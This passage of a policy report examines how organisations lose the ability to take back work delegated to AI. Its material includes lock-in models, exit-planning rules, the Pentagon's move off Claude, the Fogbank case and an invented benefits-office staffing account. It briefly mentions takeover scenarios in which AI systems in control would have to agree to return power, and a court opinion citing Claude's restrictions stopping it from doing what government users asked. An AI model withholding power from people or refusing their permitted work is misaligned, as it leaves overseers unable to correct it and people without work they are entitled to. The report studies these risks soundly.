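The model also defines an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society or organisation is from it. One human dictator would meet this definition without any AI, so reports have to include the coalition's composition as well as its size.

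In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why people could not easily leave such a state. The AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly and complicated. Huang and Vishnoi's model addresses the loss of skills. There is no response time for the other two, so the distance from the end state can't yet be converted into a date.

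Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations:

1. Researchers should develop evaluations of how AI systems affect human decision-making, alongside the existing tests of capability and safety.
2. Policymakers should consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure.
3. Organisations and governments should track who belongs to their decisive coalitions over time, because no single change may look serious.
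4. Organisations should assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

RAND is developing "agency audits" to put the first of these into practice. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. These measures describe only the present, and a falling override rate is ambiguous because it could mean that people have stopped checking or that the recommendations have improved.

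### Increasing returns and the pull of the majority

People may also delegate because others do. W. Brian Arthur gave the standard account of this effect in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Some products become more attractive as more people adopt them, because makers learn, costs fall and users can work together. Suppose buyers arrive in random order, half preferring product A by 10 points and half preferring B by 10. Each earlier buyer of a product adds 1 point to its value. Once A leads by more than 10 buyers, even people who prefer B choose A, and the lead can only grow. Arthur called this lock-in, and the winning product may not be the better one.

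*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies the idea to the choice between checking an AI system's work and accepting it. Its five strategies range from rebuilding every argument oneself to accepting output by default. Users move between them according to how much they trust the system, what errors they notice and how much effort checking takes.

Hila treats the collective result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two caseworkers compete for a bonus. If both check their AI-drafted decisions, each gets 3 points. If neither checks, each gets 1. If only one checks, that caseworker gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each gains by not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. Hila calls it delegation lock-in when even people who would rather check stop doing so because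 they can't keep pace.

Hila's version of Arthur's equation is:

U(n) = P(n) / C + rn

U is the benefit to one user of delegating, n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the result, C is the effort required, and r is the gain from doing as others do. Returns grow with adoption in Arthur's model, but in Hila's model quality falls once many people delegate, because errors spread and fewer people can spot them.

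An invented example shows when this produces lock-in. Suppose C is 1, r is 0.1, and P starts at 10 and falls by 0.05 for each of 100 users. The benefit to each user rises from 10 to 15 while quality drops from 10 to 5, so nobody has a reason to leave. If quality falls by 0.15 per user instead, the benefit drops below 8 after 40 users, and anyone who could get 8 by checking their own work would stop delegating. Lock-in therefore requires the gain from conformity to outweigh the decline in quality, and Hila has no data on either. Hila also describes outcomes without full lock-in, in which a stubborn minority keeps checking or institutions require people to disclose and document their use of AI.

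### The argument that harmful lock-in is rare

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long argued that markets seldom get stuck with a bad product. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David presented in 1985 as an inferior layout that survived by historical accident. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout weak. A wartime US Navy test that favoured Dvorak had serious flaws, and a government study in the 1950s found that retraining typists was not worth the cost.

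Their general objection is that not all lock-in is harmful. Some does no harm because the alternatives are equally good, and some is regrettable only in hindsight because nobody could have known better at the time. Lock-in is a failure only if people could have moved to something better for less than the move was worth. In that case, somebody could make money by organising the move. For example, a firm with a better product can offer discounts, lend equipment or pay for retraining.

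David replied that path dependence means only that early events affect where a process ends up. It doesn't require a mistake that someone could profitably correct, and the lack of a cheap remedy today does not show that the original path was good. Others answer that moving a whole market takes coordination, because each user gains only if many others move too, and a single firm may be unable to collect enough of the benefit to pay for the move.

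For AI, the objection applies most strongly to Huang and Vishnoi's second equation, which assumes that people never look ahead. A firm that can see its assessors losing their skill has a reason to pay for practice, just as the 0.08 cost in the earlier example moves the boundary. But this remedy needs someone who would keep the benefit. As with apprenticeships, competitors may hire the trained assessors away, and a supplier profits when its customers stay dependent.

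## Measuring how hard it is to take a delegated task back

To decide sensibly how much practice to pay for, a firm needs to know how hard a lost skill would be to get back. It can gauge this from recovery time and reversal cost, both of which it can observe, though some parts much more easily than others.

### Recovery time and reversal cost

Reversal cost is what an organisation would spend and lose during the recovery time, the period before it can again do the task unaided to a stated standard. It includes paying trainees and teachers, converting records, running two systems side by side, and any work that is late or wrong in the meantime.

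Both quantities depend heavily on the standard. Suppose the benefits office used to have 20 assessors. Six still decide claims by hand. Eight have moved to other jobs in the ministry and would need a three-month refresher course, at 60,000 dollars a year each. The office would have to fill the other six posts with beginners, who need five years of training at 50,000 dollars a year.

| Standard | Recovery time | Reversal cost, without late claims |
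|---|---|---|
| 30% of the old capacity | None | None |
| 70% | 3 months | 120,000 dollars |
| 100% | 5 years | 1.62 million dollars |

The last 30 per cent takes nearly all the time and money, so a recovery time taken from any single row would mislead the office's managers.

For a delegated task, the timescale of interest in the IPCC's definition of irreversibility is the time available, meaning how long the organisation can go without the task being done to the standard. A delegation is irreversible in practice if recovery takes much longer than the time available. If claimants can wait four weeks, a recovery time of five years is 65 times the time available. If the supplier gives four years' notice, the same recovery time is only 1.25 times the time available, and the office could probably close the gap by hiring a few experienced people. There is no agreed threshold for "much longer",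 so it seems better to report the ratio than to classify the delegation as reversible or irreversible.

The standard also has to state what counts as recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a civilisation could recover from a catastrophe without rebuilding today's institutions or technologies. An office could likewise recover by buying a different AI system, which would end its supplier lock-in but not its skill lock-in. Recovering from each kind of lock-in can take a very different length of time, so the office needs a figure for each.

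The most direct way to observe the first row of the table is a drill, in which staff decide a random sample of claims without the system and someone checks their speed and accuracy. Drills need to be fairly large. If staff get 8 per cent of 200 claims wrong, the margin of error is nearly 4 percentage points either way, so the office could not be sure that they were doing worse than in earlier years, when the error rate was 5 per cent. Drills cannot be used to observe the third row, because they would have to last five years. The benchmark of reversibility that Moon and Boudreaux call for would therefore have to combine drills with personnel records and with cases in which somebody actually had to take a delegated task back.

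### Rules that already require a way out

Financial regulators have required something close to this for several years. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (Regulation 2022/2554) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its Article 28 covers computing services that support critical or important functions, which could include an AI model that a bank rents from a supplier. Firms must be able to end a contract without disrupting their business, breaching other rules or harming the service to clients (Springlex, 2022). They must document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically, and they must plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. The plans have to allow for a decline in quality as well as a supplier's collapse (myctrl.tools, *Article 28.8*). Planning for a decline in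 quality is useful with AI because a supplier's update can change how a model behaves.

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2021) sets similar expectations for banks and insurers. It gives particular weight to the "stressed exit", in which a firm has to leave suddenly because its supplier has failed, rather than to a planned exit. According to *Banking on resilience*, a guide from the British technology trade association techUK, firms have to test their exit plans and present the results to the regulator. One measure the regulator suggests is escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the software and releases it if the supplier fails. NCC Group, which quotes the passage, sells escrow services.

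British firms must also set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption to an important service that they could accept, usually given as a length of time. This is the time available in the test for irreversibility, so a bank that has tested a stressed exit already knows both how long the exit would take and how long it has. The European article sets no such limit for an exit. Both sets of rules leave a gap for AI, because a bank could satisfy them by lining up a second AI supplier even if none of its staff could still do the work.

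In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013), the economist Aviel Verbruggen calls a decision revocable if the people who made it can withdraw it, and reversible if its effects can be undone. The managers of the benefits office can revoke the closure of the training scheme at any time, but they would still have no new assessors for five years. A four-year contract with no way out is irrevocable, yet it may do no lasting harm if the staff keep practising. A right to terminate a contract makes a decision revocable but does not by itself make it reversible. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports a similar view from Copla, a compliance software company, that many institutions mistake termination rights for an exit.

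Copla's view comes from a company with something to sell, and nobody appears to have published figures on how often tested exit plans work. Individual failures give some idea of what can go wrong. TSB, a British bank, spent more than two years preparing to leave the computer platform of its former owner, Lloyds. When it moved in April 2018, up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts, and normal service did not return until December. The bank put its losses at about 330 million pounds, and regulators fined it a further 48.65 million in 2022. This happened before the current rules, so it is not evidence that they fail. But a firm in a stressed exit does not have TSB's advantages of choosing its own date and having years to prepare.

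### The Pentagon's withdrawal from Claude

The largest known case of an organisation giving up an AI system on a deadline is the US defence department's withdrawal from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude was the first AI model on the department's classified networks, and Anthropic signed a contract worth up to 200 million dollars in July 2025. The department wanted Claude available for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. During the negotiations, an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

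On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and allowed no more than six months for the changeover, or until 27 August, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that a memo of 6 March gave 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September, and that an almost identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, which moved it to 29 September. CBS News reported that the March memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and allowed exemptions only for critical work with no viable alternative.

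Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, quotes the head of a contractor who expected that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had already gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Palantir, the company behind Maven, the military's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, had to rebuild parts of its software because it had used Claude's coding tool to write many of the workflows. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called the swap itself simple, but everything that people had built around the model was slow to replace.

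The move took about seven months, roughly a sixth longer than first allowed, so the delegation was far from irreversible. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre. The department had help that others might lack. Rival suppliers were already negotiating for access to its classified networks, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the blacklisting.

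The move's effect on the quality of the work is much less clear. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Both men had an interest in saying so. However, an unnamed official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That comparison is unfair to the replacements, because the official blamed restrictions on the government platform, which did not let users build AI agents or connect the models to their email. Nobody has published a measurement of the same work before and after the change, or a total cost.

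Reluctance accounted for some of the seven months. According to the Reuters report, some staff stalled, and officials and contractors were considering how to leave in a way that would let them return quickly if the dispute ended. An organisation that expects to go back will be slow to leave, so its observed recovery time may be longer than it would need in an emergency.

The dispute has also reached the courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law, along with wider measures against the company, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion under a second law, by two votes to one. The majority opinion relied partly on occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users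 asked (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). If Anthropic wins, the exclusion will have proved revocable, but the department could still stay with its new suppliers, and going back would mean rebuilding the workflows a second time.

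The case is of limited use for studying AI lock-in, mainly because the department changed suppliers and took hardly any work back from AI. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and the department's remedy was to use several. The nearest thing to evidence on human skill is about checking AI output. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that operators had learned where Claude tends to go wrong, and would keep looking for its mistakes while the new model made different ones.

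### Outages, bans and a change of mind

When an AI service suddenly disappears, researchers can compare the output of people who lost it with that of people who still have it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Part of that recovery may have come from people evading the ban, since they made more use of tools for getting round it.

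The result did not hold up well in the same two researchers' later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, too short a time for much skill to fade. The ban is therefore better evidence about disrupted habits than about lost ability, and a ban today could have quite different effects.

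Service outages show how much people depend on AI over a few hours. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) found that share trading falls while ChatGPT is down, especially in companies that have just been in the news. Some investors evidently wait for the service to come back. Such short outages don't show whether they could have managed without it, because they lose little by waiting.

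In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were going up, and that the bank was paying overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. The reversal took only weeks because the people who knew the work had not yet left. Reversing the cuts two years later would have meant hiring and training new staff.

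### What it took to make Fogbank again

The best-documented case of a completely lost skill is the manufacture of Fogbank, the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The government's Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989, and then nobody made any for almost two decades. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish one type and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with the expertise had retired or left.

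Engineers built a new facility and followed the old records as well as they could, but the material had defects. In 2008, after spending 69 million dollars on the production problems, the agency made usable Fogbank, and the warhead programme was at least a year late. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, and the modern plant removed it when cleaning the ingredient.

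Recovery took about eight years from the start of the programme. The agency had roughly seven before it needed the first refurbished warhead, so this loss was also reversible, though recovery came about a year late. In a crisis that required new warheads within a year, the loss would have been irreversible in practice. The impurity is more worrying for an office that plans to rely on its manuals, because no manual could have recorded something that nobody knew. The gap could be found only by trying to make the material again. For the same reason, an estimate of recovery time based on documents alone is likely to be too short.

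### The value of a way back that nobody uses

Keeping a few assessors in practice costs money every year, and if the AI system works well the office will never need them. Two papers from 1974 explain why the expense can still be worthwhile. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Development is permanent, while leaving the land alone keeps both choices open until people know more. They showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, that someone who replaces every uncertain outcome with its average will too often choose the irreversible option.

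Suppose the benefits office can delegate all claims this year and dismiss its assessors, which saves 1 million dollars a year, or delegate the claims but keep a small team practised in assessing them, which saves 0.7 million. The system has a 30 per cent chance of proving unreliable in the second year. An office without assessors would then lose 2 million in wrong payments and appeals, whereas an office with a team could take the work back and break even. If the system proves reliable, the office can dismiss the team and save the full million.

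| Millions of dollars | Dismiss everyone | Keep a small team |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Year 2, system reliable (70%) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Year 2, system unreliable (30%) | −2.0 | 0 |
| Expected total | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Keeping the team is better by 0.3 million on average, although seven times out of ten the office pays for it and never uses it. The advantage comes entirely from learning. If the managers had to settle on a course for year 2 before finding out how reliable the system was, they would look at the averages. Delegation would give 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 2.0, or 0.1 million, and taking the work back would give nothing. They would delegate, the team would have been a waste, and the total would be 0.8 million. In symbols, with D for the second-year result of delegating and H for the result of taking the work back, the value of the open choice is:

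E[max(D, H)] − max(E[D], E[H]) = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 million dollars

E is the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the average when the managers choose after learning how reliable the system is, and the second is the highest average they can get by choosing before. Since the team costs 0.3 million, the net gain is 0.3 million. The net gain falls to zero if the chance of an unreliable system is 15 per cent, because 0.15 × 2.0 million equals the cost of the team.

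Economists who applied the argument to climate policy found a complication, which is that money spent on avoiding an irreversible change can itself be impossible to recover. Charles Kolstad pointed this out in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996). A country that closes its coal plants early cannot get that money back if warming turns out to be mild. Similarly, the office can't recover the 0.3 million it spent on a team it did not need. The table already counts that loss, but a manager who had spent 3 million on practice would have made the opposite mistake by spending too much.

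The result also depends on recovery time. The example assumes that the small team can take over as soon as the system fails. Suppose instead that the team needs half a year to get back up to strength, and that the office loses 1 million dollars in the meantime. The expected total then falls to 0.7 + 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.0, or 1.1 million, the same as for an office that dismissed everyone. A team that took longer than that would not be worth its cost, so the managers would need to run a drill to find out whether theirs could recover quickly enough.

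## A trial commitment account for one AI delegation, and the objections to it

A benefits office could fill in most parts of a commitment figure from its own staff records. The account below does so for an invented office with invented starting numbers.

### An office that trains fewer people

The office has 200 staff who can decide claims unaided. Each year ten per cent of them leave and 20 newly trained people replace them, so the number holds steady. Then an AI system takes over first decisions. Trainees used to learn by making those decisions, and with few left to practise on, only 5 people qualify each year. Training takes two years rather than the five in earlier examples, which is closer to the real figure for American disability examiners.

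From then on, the office keeps nine-tenths of its qualified staff each year and gains 5:

staff next year = 0.9 × staff this year + 5

The decline ends at 50, because 10 per cent of 50 is 5, so the number of people joining each year again equals the number leaving. After n years the office has 50 + 150 × 0.9^n qualified staff. This is the equation for delayed sea-level rise in yearly steps, measured in people instead of metres, with a final level of 50 and a response time of about ten years.

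| Year | Qualified staff | Lost so far | Still to be lost if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 150 |
| 5 | 139 | 61 | 89 |
| 7 | 122 | 78 | 72 |
| 8 | 115 | 85 | 65 |
| 10 | 102 | 98 | 52 |
| 20 | 68 | 132 | 18 |

If the office would need 120 qualified staff to take first decisions back from the AI system, it loses that option after about seven years. Claimants might notice nothing, since the system is still deciding their claims on time. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls this kind of loss "capability debt", because a firm keeps up its output by borrowing against what its people will understand later.

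The figure of 120 is a threshold in a weaker sense than Greenland's melting point. When the office passes it, the managers lose a choice, but nothing speeds up.

### Undoing the delegation at different dates

If the managers reverse the decision on day one, 20 people a year go on qualifying and the committed loss is zero.

After five years, restarting training no longer stops the decline at once. New trainees need two years to qualify, and in that time the number of qualified staff falls from 139 to 122 before it starts to rise. The loss of these 17 people is committed in the strict sense, because by then no decision about training could prevent it. Year 5 is also about the last time a restart would keep the office above 120 qualified staff, and the staff records would not show any problem until two years later.

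At year 10 the office has 102 qualified staff. If it restarts training then, 20 people a year begin to qualify two years later. The office keeps losing staff while they train, so it drops to 92 before the first of them qualify and takes nearly five years from the restart to reach 120. If 20 a year could qualify immediately, it would take about two years, so the two years of training delay recovery by about three. Getting back to 190 would take until about year 35.

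The account as the managers might write it on day one looks like this:

| Part | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment scenario | The AI system keeps making first decisions, and 5 people a year qualify | An assumption, so not graded |
| Horizon | 10 years | A choice, so not graded |
| Realised loss | None | High, from a count of staff |
| Unrealised loss | 98 staff by year 10, and 150 eventually | Medium for year 10, low after that, because the leaving rate may change |
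| Unrealised loss if reversed today | None | High |
| Threshold | 120 staff, passed after about 7 years, with year 5 the last safe date to restart training | Low, because nobody has tested whether 120 would be enough |
| Recovery time | About 5 years to regain 120, starting from year 10 | Low, because it assumes that enough good trainees apply |

The estimate of committed sea-level rise from past emissions fell by about two-thirds between two versions of the same model, so the managers should expect their own first figures to change. A bank could add an account like this to the exit plans its regulators already require.

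### How the invented numbers compare with real offices

In the United States, state agencies called disability determination services decide whether applicants to the Social Security Administration (SSA) are medically disabled. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times at State Disability Determination Services* (2025) found that between 13 and 25 per cent of the agencies' examiners left each year from 2019 to 2023, averaging 19 per cent. The invented rate of 10 per cent is therefore optimistic for this kind of work.

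The table shows what happens to the invented office at these rates. In each row, until the AI system arrived, the office trained enough people to replace everyone who left, and afterwards it trained a quarter as many.

| Share of staff leaving each year | Years until fewer than 120 remain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 |
| 13% | 5.5 |
| 19% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 2.6 |

At the actual average rate of examiner departures, the office declines twice as fast as in the original account. The rate also varies widely by state. Vermont lost only 4.6 per cent of its examiners a year, which its managers attributed to a career ladder with rising pay, while Montana lost 44.8 per cent. An account that used the national average would be badly wrong for either state.

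The American figures also suggest that a real recovery would be slower than the invented one. New examiners train for about a year, and the benefit to the office comes after about two. Experienced staff must stop or reduce their own casework to teach them. The independent Social Security Advisory Board (2025) reports that the state agencies had about as many examiners in 2021 as in 2018 but decided 20 per cent fewer claims. SSA's actuaries attributed the fall to a 21 per cent drop in the number of fully trained examiners free to work on claims, because so many were teaching.

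If the invented office needs one teacher for every four trainees, its 40 trainees take up 10 qualified staff. It then needs 130 qualified staff to have 120 working on claims, and a recovery that starts in year 10 takes about six years instead of about five.

Waiting times can keep rising even after staff return. The state agencies had 6,266 experienced examiners in 2019, 5,594 in 2023 and 6,072 in 2024, regaining about 70 per cent of the loss. The average claim still took 238 days in 2024, up from 219 the year before and 121 in 2019, because nearly 1.2 million claims were already waiting.

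AI did not cause any of this. The pandemic, hiring freezes and low pay all contributed, and the auditors report only that the staff losses coincided with the delays. The SSA itself, which takes applications and pays the benefits, has made deeper cuts since. According to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, a paper from CBPP, a research institute that opposes the cuts, the agency has fewer early-career staff than at any time in over two decades. Its hiring records would be a good way to test the account's arithmetic without involving AI.

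Present uses of AI in American benefits offices are more modest than the invented one. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in systems that analyse food-aid cases and flag possible problems. States have a strong reason to go further, because most of those with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more will eventually have to pay 5 to 15 per cent of the benefits themselves. The national error rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025. Some managers in the disability agencies told the auditors that AI could take over the cumbersome step of assessing whether a claimant's skills would transfer to other work.

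### Units and stopping points

Sea level has an obvious unit, and meltwater from any source ends up in the same ocean, but there is no agreed unit for reliance on AI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that even AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each additional unit always means the same increase.

One candidate for a general unit is the index in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026). The index is what a person could have achieved alone, before taking any advice from an AI system, minus what they can expect to achieve after a period of taking it. Both amounts are judged by the person's original goals, and a helpful adviser lowers the index. This works in a mathematical model where the goals are specified, but an office would struggle to use it because managers, assessors and claimants want different things.

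Counting qualified staff avoids much of the problem, but it treats everyone as equally able, including people who have not decided a claim themselves for years. Suppose average ability also falls by 3 per cent a year, an invented rate. After five years the office would have 139 qualified people but the equivalent of only 119, so it would pass the threshold two years earlier than the head count indicates. A head count is therefore a lower bound on the loss unless the office also runs drills.

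The stopping point is harder to settle. The sea would still rise if emissions fell to zero, but zero delegation means that people do the work again, which on day one leaves no commitment. Any estimate above zero has to assume that the office keeps making certain choices, as estimates of committed emissions from power stations assume that the stations keep running.

A formal result about automation has the same limitation. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that once an AI system costs less than a person, after allowing for the risk of errors, a firm that minimises its costs never switches back. The paper calls this irreversibility, but the proof holds human costs and the firm's rules fixed and assumes that switching is almost free. Better-trained staff, a riskier AI system or a new regulation could return the work to people.

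The objection is correct that no scenario is the natural one. The account can answer it by giving both the loss if delegation continues and the loss if it is reversed immediately, since a reader who sees only one will misjudge the position. Counted ten years ahead, these losses are 98 and zero on day one. Five years later, again counted ten years ahead, they would be 58 and 17, with the second measured at its worst point.

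### People react to forecasts

Unlike an ice sheet, a workforce responds to what is published about it. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this point central to *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique of gradual AI scenarios. It mainly criticises the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller harms from AI that accumulate until society collapses. The only feedback in either is the kind that makes matters worse. In Jedlička's view, they leave out people who see what is happening and organise against it.

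Such resistance has happened many times. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now affected are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Reactions will also differ between the European Union, China and the United States, because their institutions are very different.

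Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect the technology. Expecting the breakthrough might then prevent it, which is a stronger claim than that people resist. A forecast of disempowerment could likewise prevent the outcome it predicts.

Most of this criticism does not undermine a commitment account, because the account does not predict what people will do. If the assessors' union reads it in year 2 and wins back the training places, the account has been useful and its figures are still right for the scenario they described, but a forecast of the number of assessors in 2036 would have been wrong.

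Forecasts can also fulfil themselves, as when customers who fear for a bank withdraw their money and bring it down. Assessors who read a forecast that their office will shrink may look for other jobs. If the account raises the leaving rate from 10 to 15 per cent, the office falls to 120 after four years instead of seven. Jedlička's paper gives no way to tell which reaction is more likely. Jedlička also allows that the future could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval.

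### Dependence that does no harm

Few households could light or heat themselves for long without electricity, and hardly anyone regrets this. Yet a commitment account from 1900 might have listed the loss of skill in trimming oil lamps as alarming. Relying on an AI system that decides claims faster and more fairly than people did could be as worthwhile as relying on electricity.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, points out that most proposed indicators can't distinguish the two kinds of dependence. If everybody uses AI to write all their code, they may have lost control of something important or may simply be getting more done. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* proposes two usage figures with the same problem, the share of actions that AI systems start and the rate at which people override them. It also suggests a better question, whether the person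 who approves a decision works through the reasons again or only signs it.

The online post suggests testing the human reviewer with cases that ought to be rejected and counting how many get through. The benefits office could mix 50 claims with planted mistakes into the AI system's output. If the staff catch 45, their review is real, and if they catch 5, it is a formality, even if the override rate on ordinary claims is the same. A reader of the post warns that such tests favour failures that are easy to plant, and would miss an official who notices a mistake but keeps quiet for fear of being blamed.

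*Who's in Charge?* (2026) tries to grade how much people depend on AI from their conversations on Claude.ai. At the lowest level of reliance, AI is one tool among many. At the "moderate" level, the person has difficulty functioning without AI and is distressed when it is unavailable. That distinction is close to the one an account needs, but it describes individual users and relies on what shows up in their conversations. An office can cope badly without its system even if no employee is distressed.

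The account counts the people who could take the work back, so heavy use alone adds nothing to the loss. But it cannot show that the loss matters, which depends on whether the office would ever need its 120 assessors and how long claimants could wait. Hospitals rely on the electricity grid but keep generators because a short failure could kill patients, while most homes have none. If another supplier could take over in a week, a sensible threshold for the benefits office might be 20 people to check the changeover, and the office would never fall below it.

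Even a serious loss here would be far from the catastrophe some writers fear. An office that could recover in five years would not meet Sienicki and Sienicki's test for permanent disempowerment.

### A threshold that moves

The account's least believable assumption is that the AI system stays the same for ten years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that pace, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year and double 33 times in ten years, but an extrapolation that long is too unreliable to use in a calculation.

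The trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

This may not apply as well to benefit claims. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models do best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A disability examiner must judge how severe an illness is and how it will develop, and a mistake may be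 found only on appeal. Claims work probably changes more slowly than coding, though nobody has measured by how much.

A better system can move the office's threshold. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, it enlarges the region from which people slide into full dependence. It can also raise the number of staff needed to take the work back. If faster decisions encourage 30 per cent more people to apply, the office needs 156 assessors instead of 120, and it falls below that number after a little over three years. The threshold could also move the other way if AI tutors train assessors faster.

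The best response is to date the account and redo it every year, with a horizon short enough for the assumption to be tolerable. *The Capability Transfer* supports this with a model of how a firm's junior staff become senior. The supplier's rate of improvement, which the firm cannot control, determines most of the timing. The firm does control how juniors use the system, and this determines whether any of them become experts. In the model's worst scenario, a firm orders everyone to use AI first. It saves little on wages and ends up worse off than the baseline on every measure, with an "adaptability tax", the model's term for the cost of lost adaptability, from 2028. For the benefits office, the number of newly trained people, 5 a year, is therefore more useful to watch than the system's test scores.

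### Response times that nobody has measured

The leaving rate comes from personnel records, and the training time is known. The rate at which the people who stay lose skill is much less certain.

Park and colleagues report that their four fitted rates of forgetting differ about 25-fold, from 0.002 to 0.047, but the rates are in different units. The highest is per 90-minute school session. The others are 0.02 a week for doctors doing colonoscopies, 0.01 a month for people who navigate by GPS, and 0.002 a month for airline pilots. In the same unit, the doctors forget more than 40 times as fast as the pilots. In the model, someone who delegates everything loses half their skill in about eight months at the doctors' rate and in 29 years at the pilots' rate. An office choosing among these rates could justify a very wide range of figures.

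How unaided performance changes with the amount of delegation is also unknown. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) considers whether it falls steadily as people delegate more, or holds up until some critical amount and then drops sharply. The paper predicts the sharp drop, and says that a strictly linear decline across people with very different histories of delegation would prove it wrong. It leaves open how quickly people recover and how this varies with their expertise.

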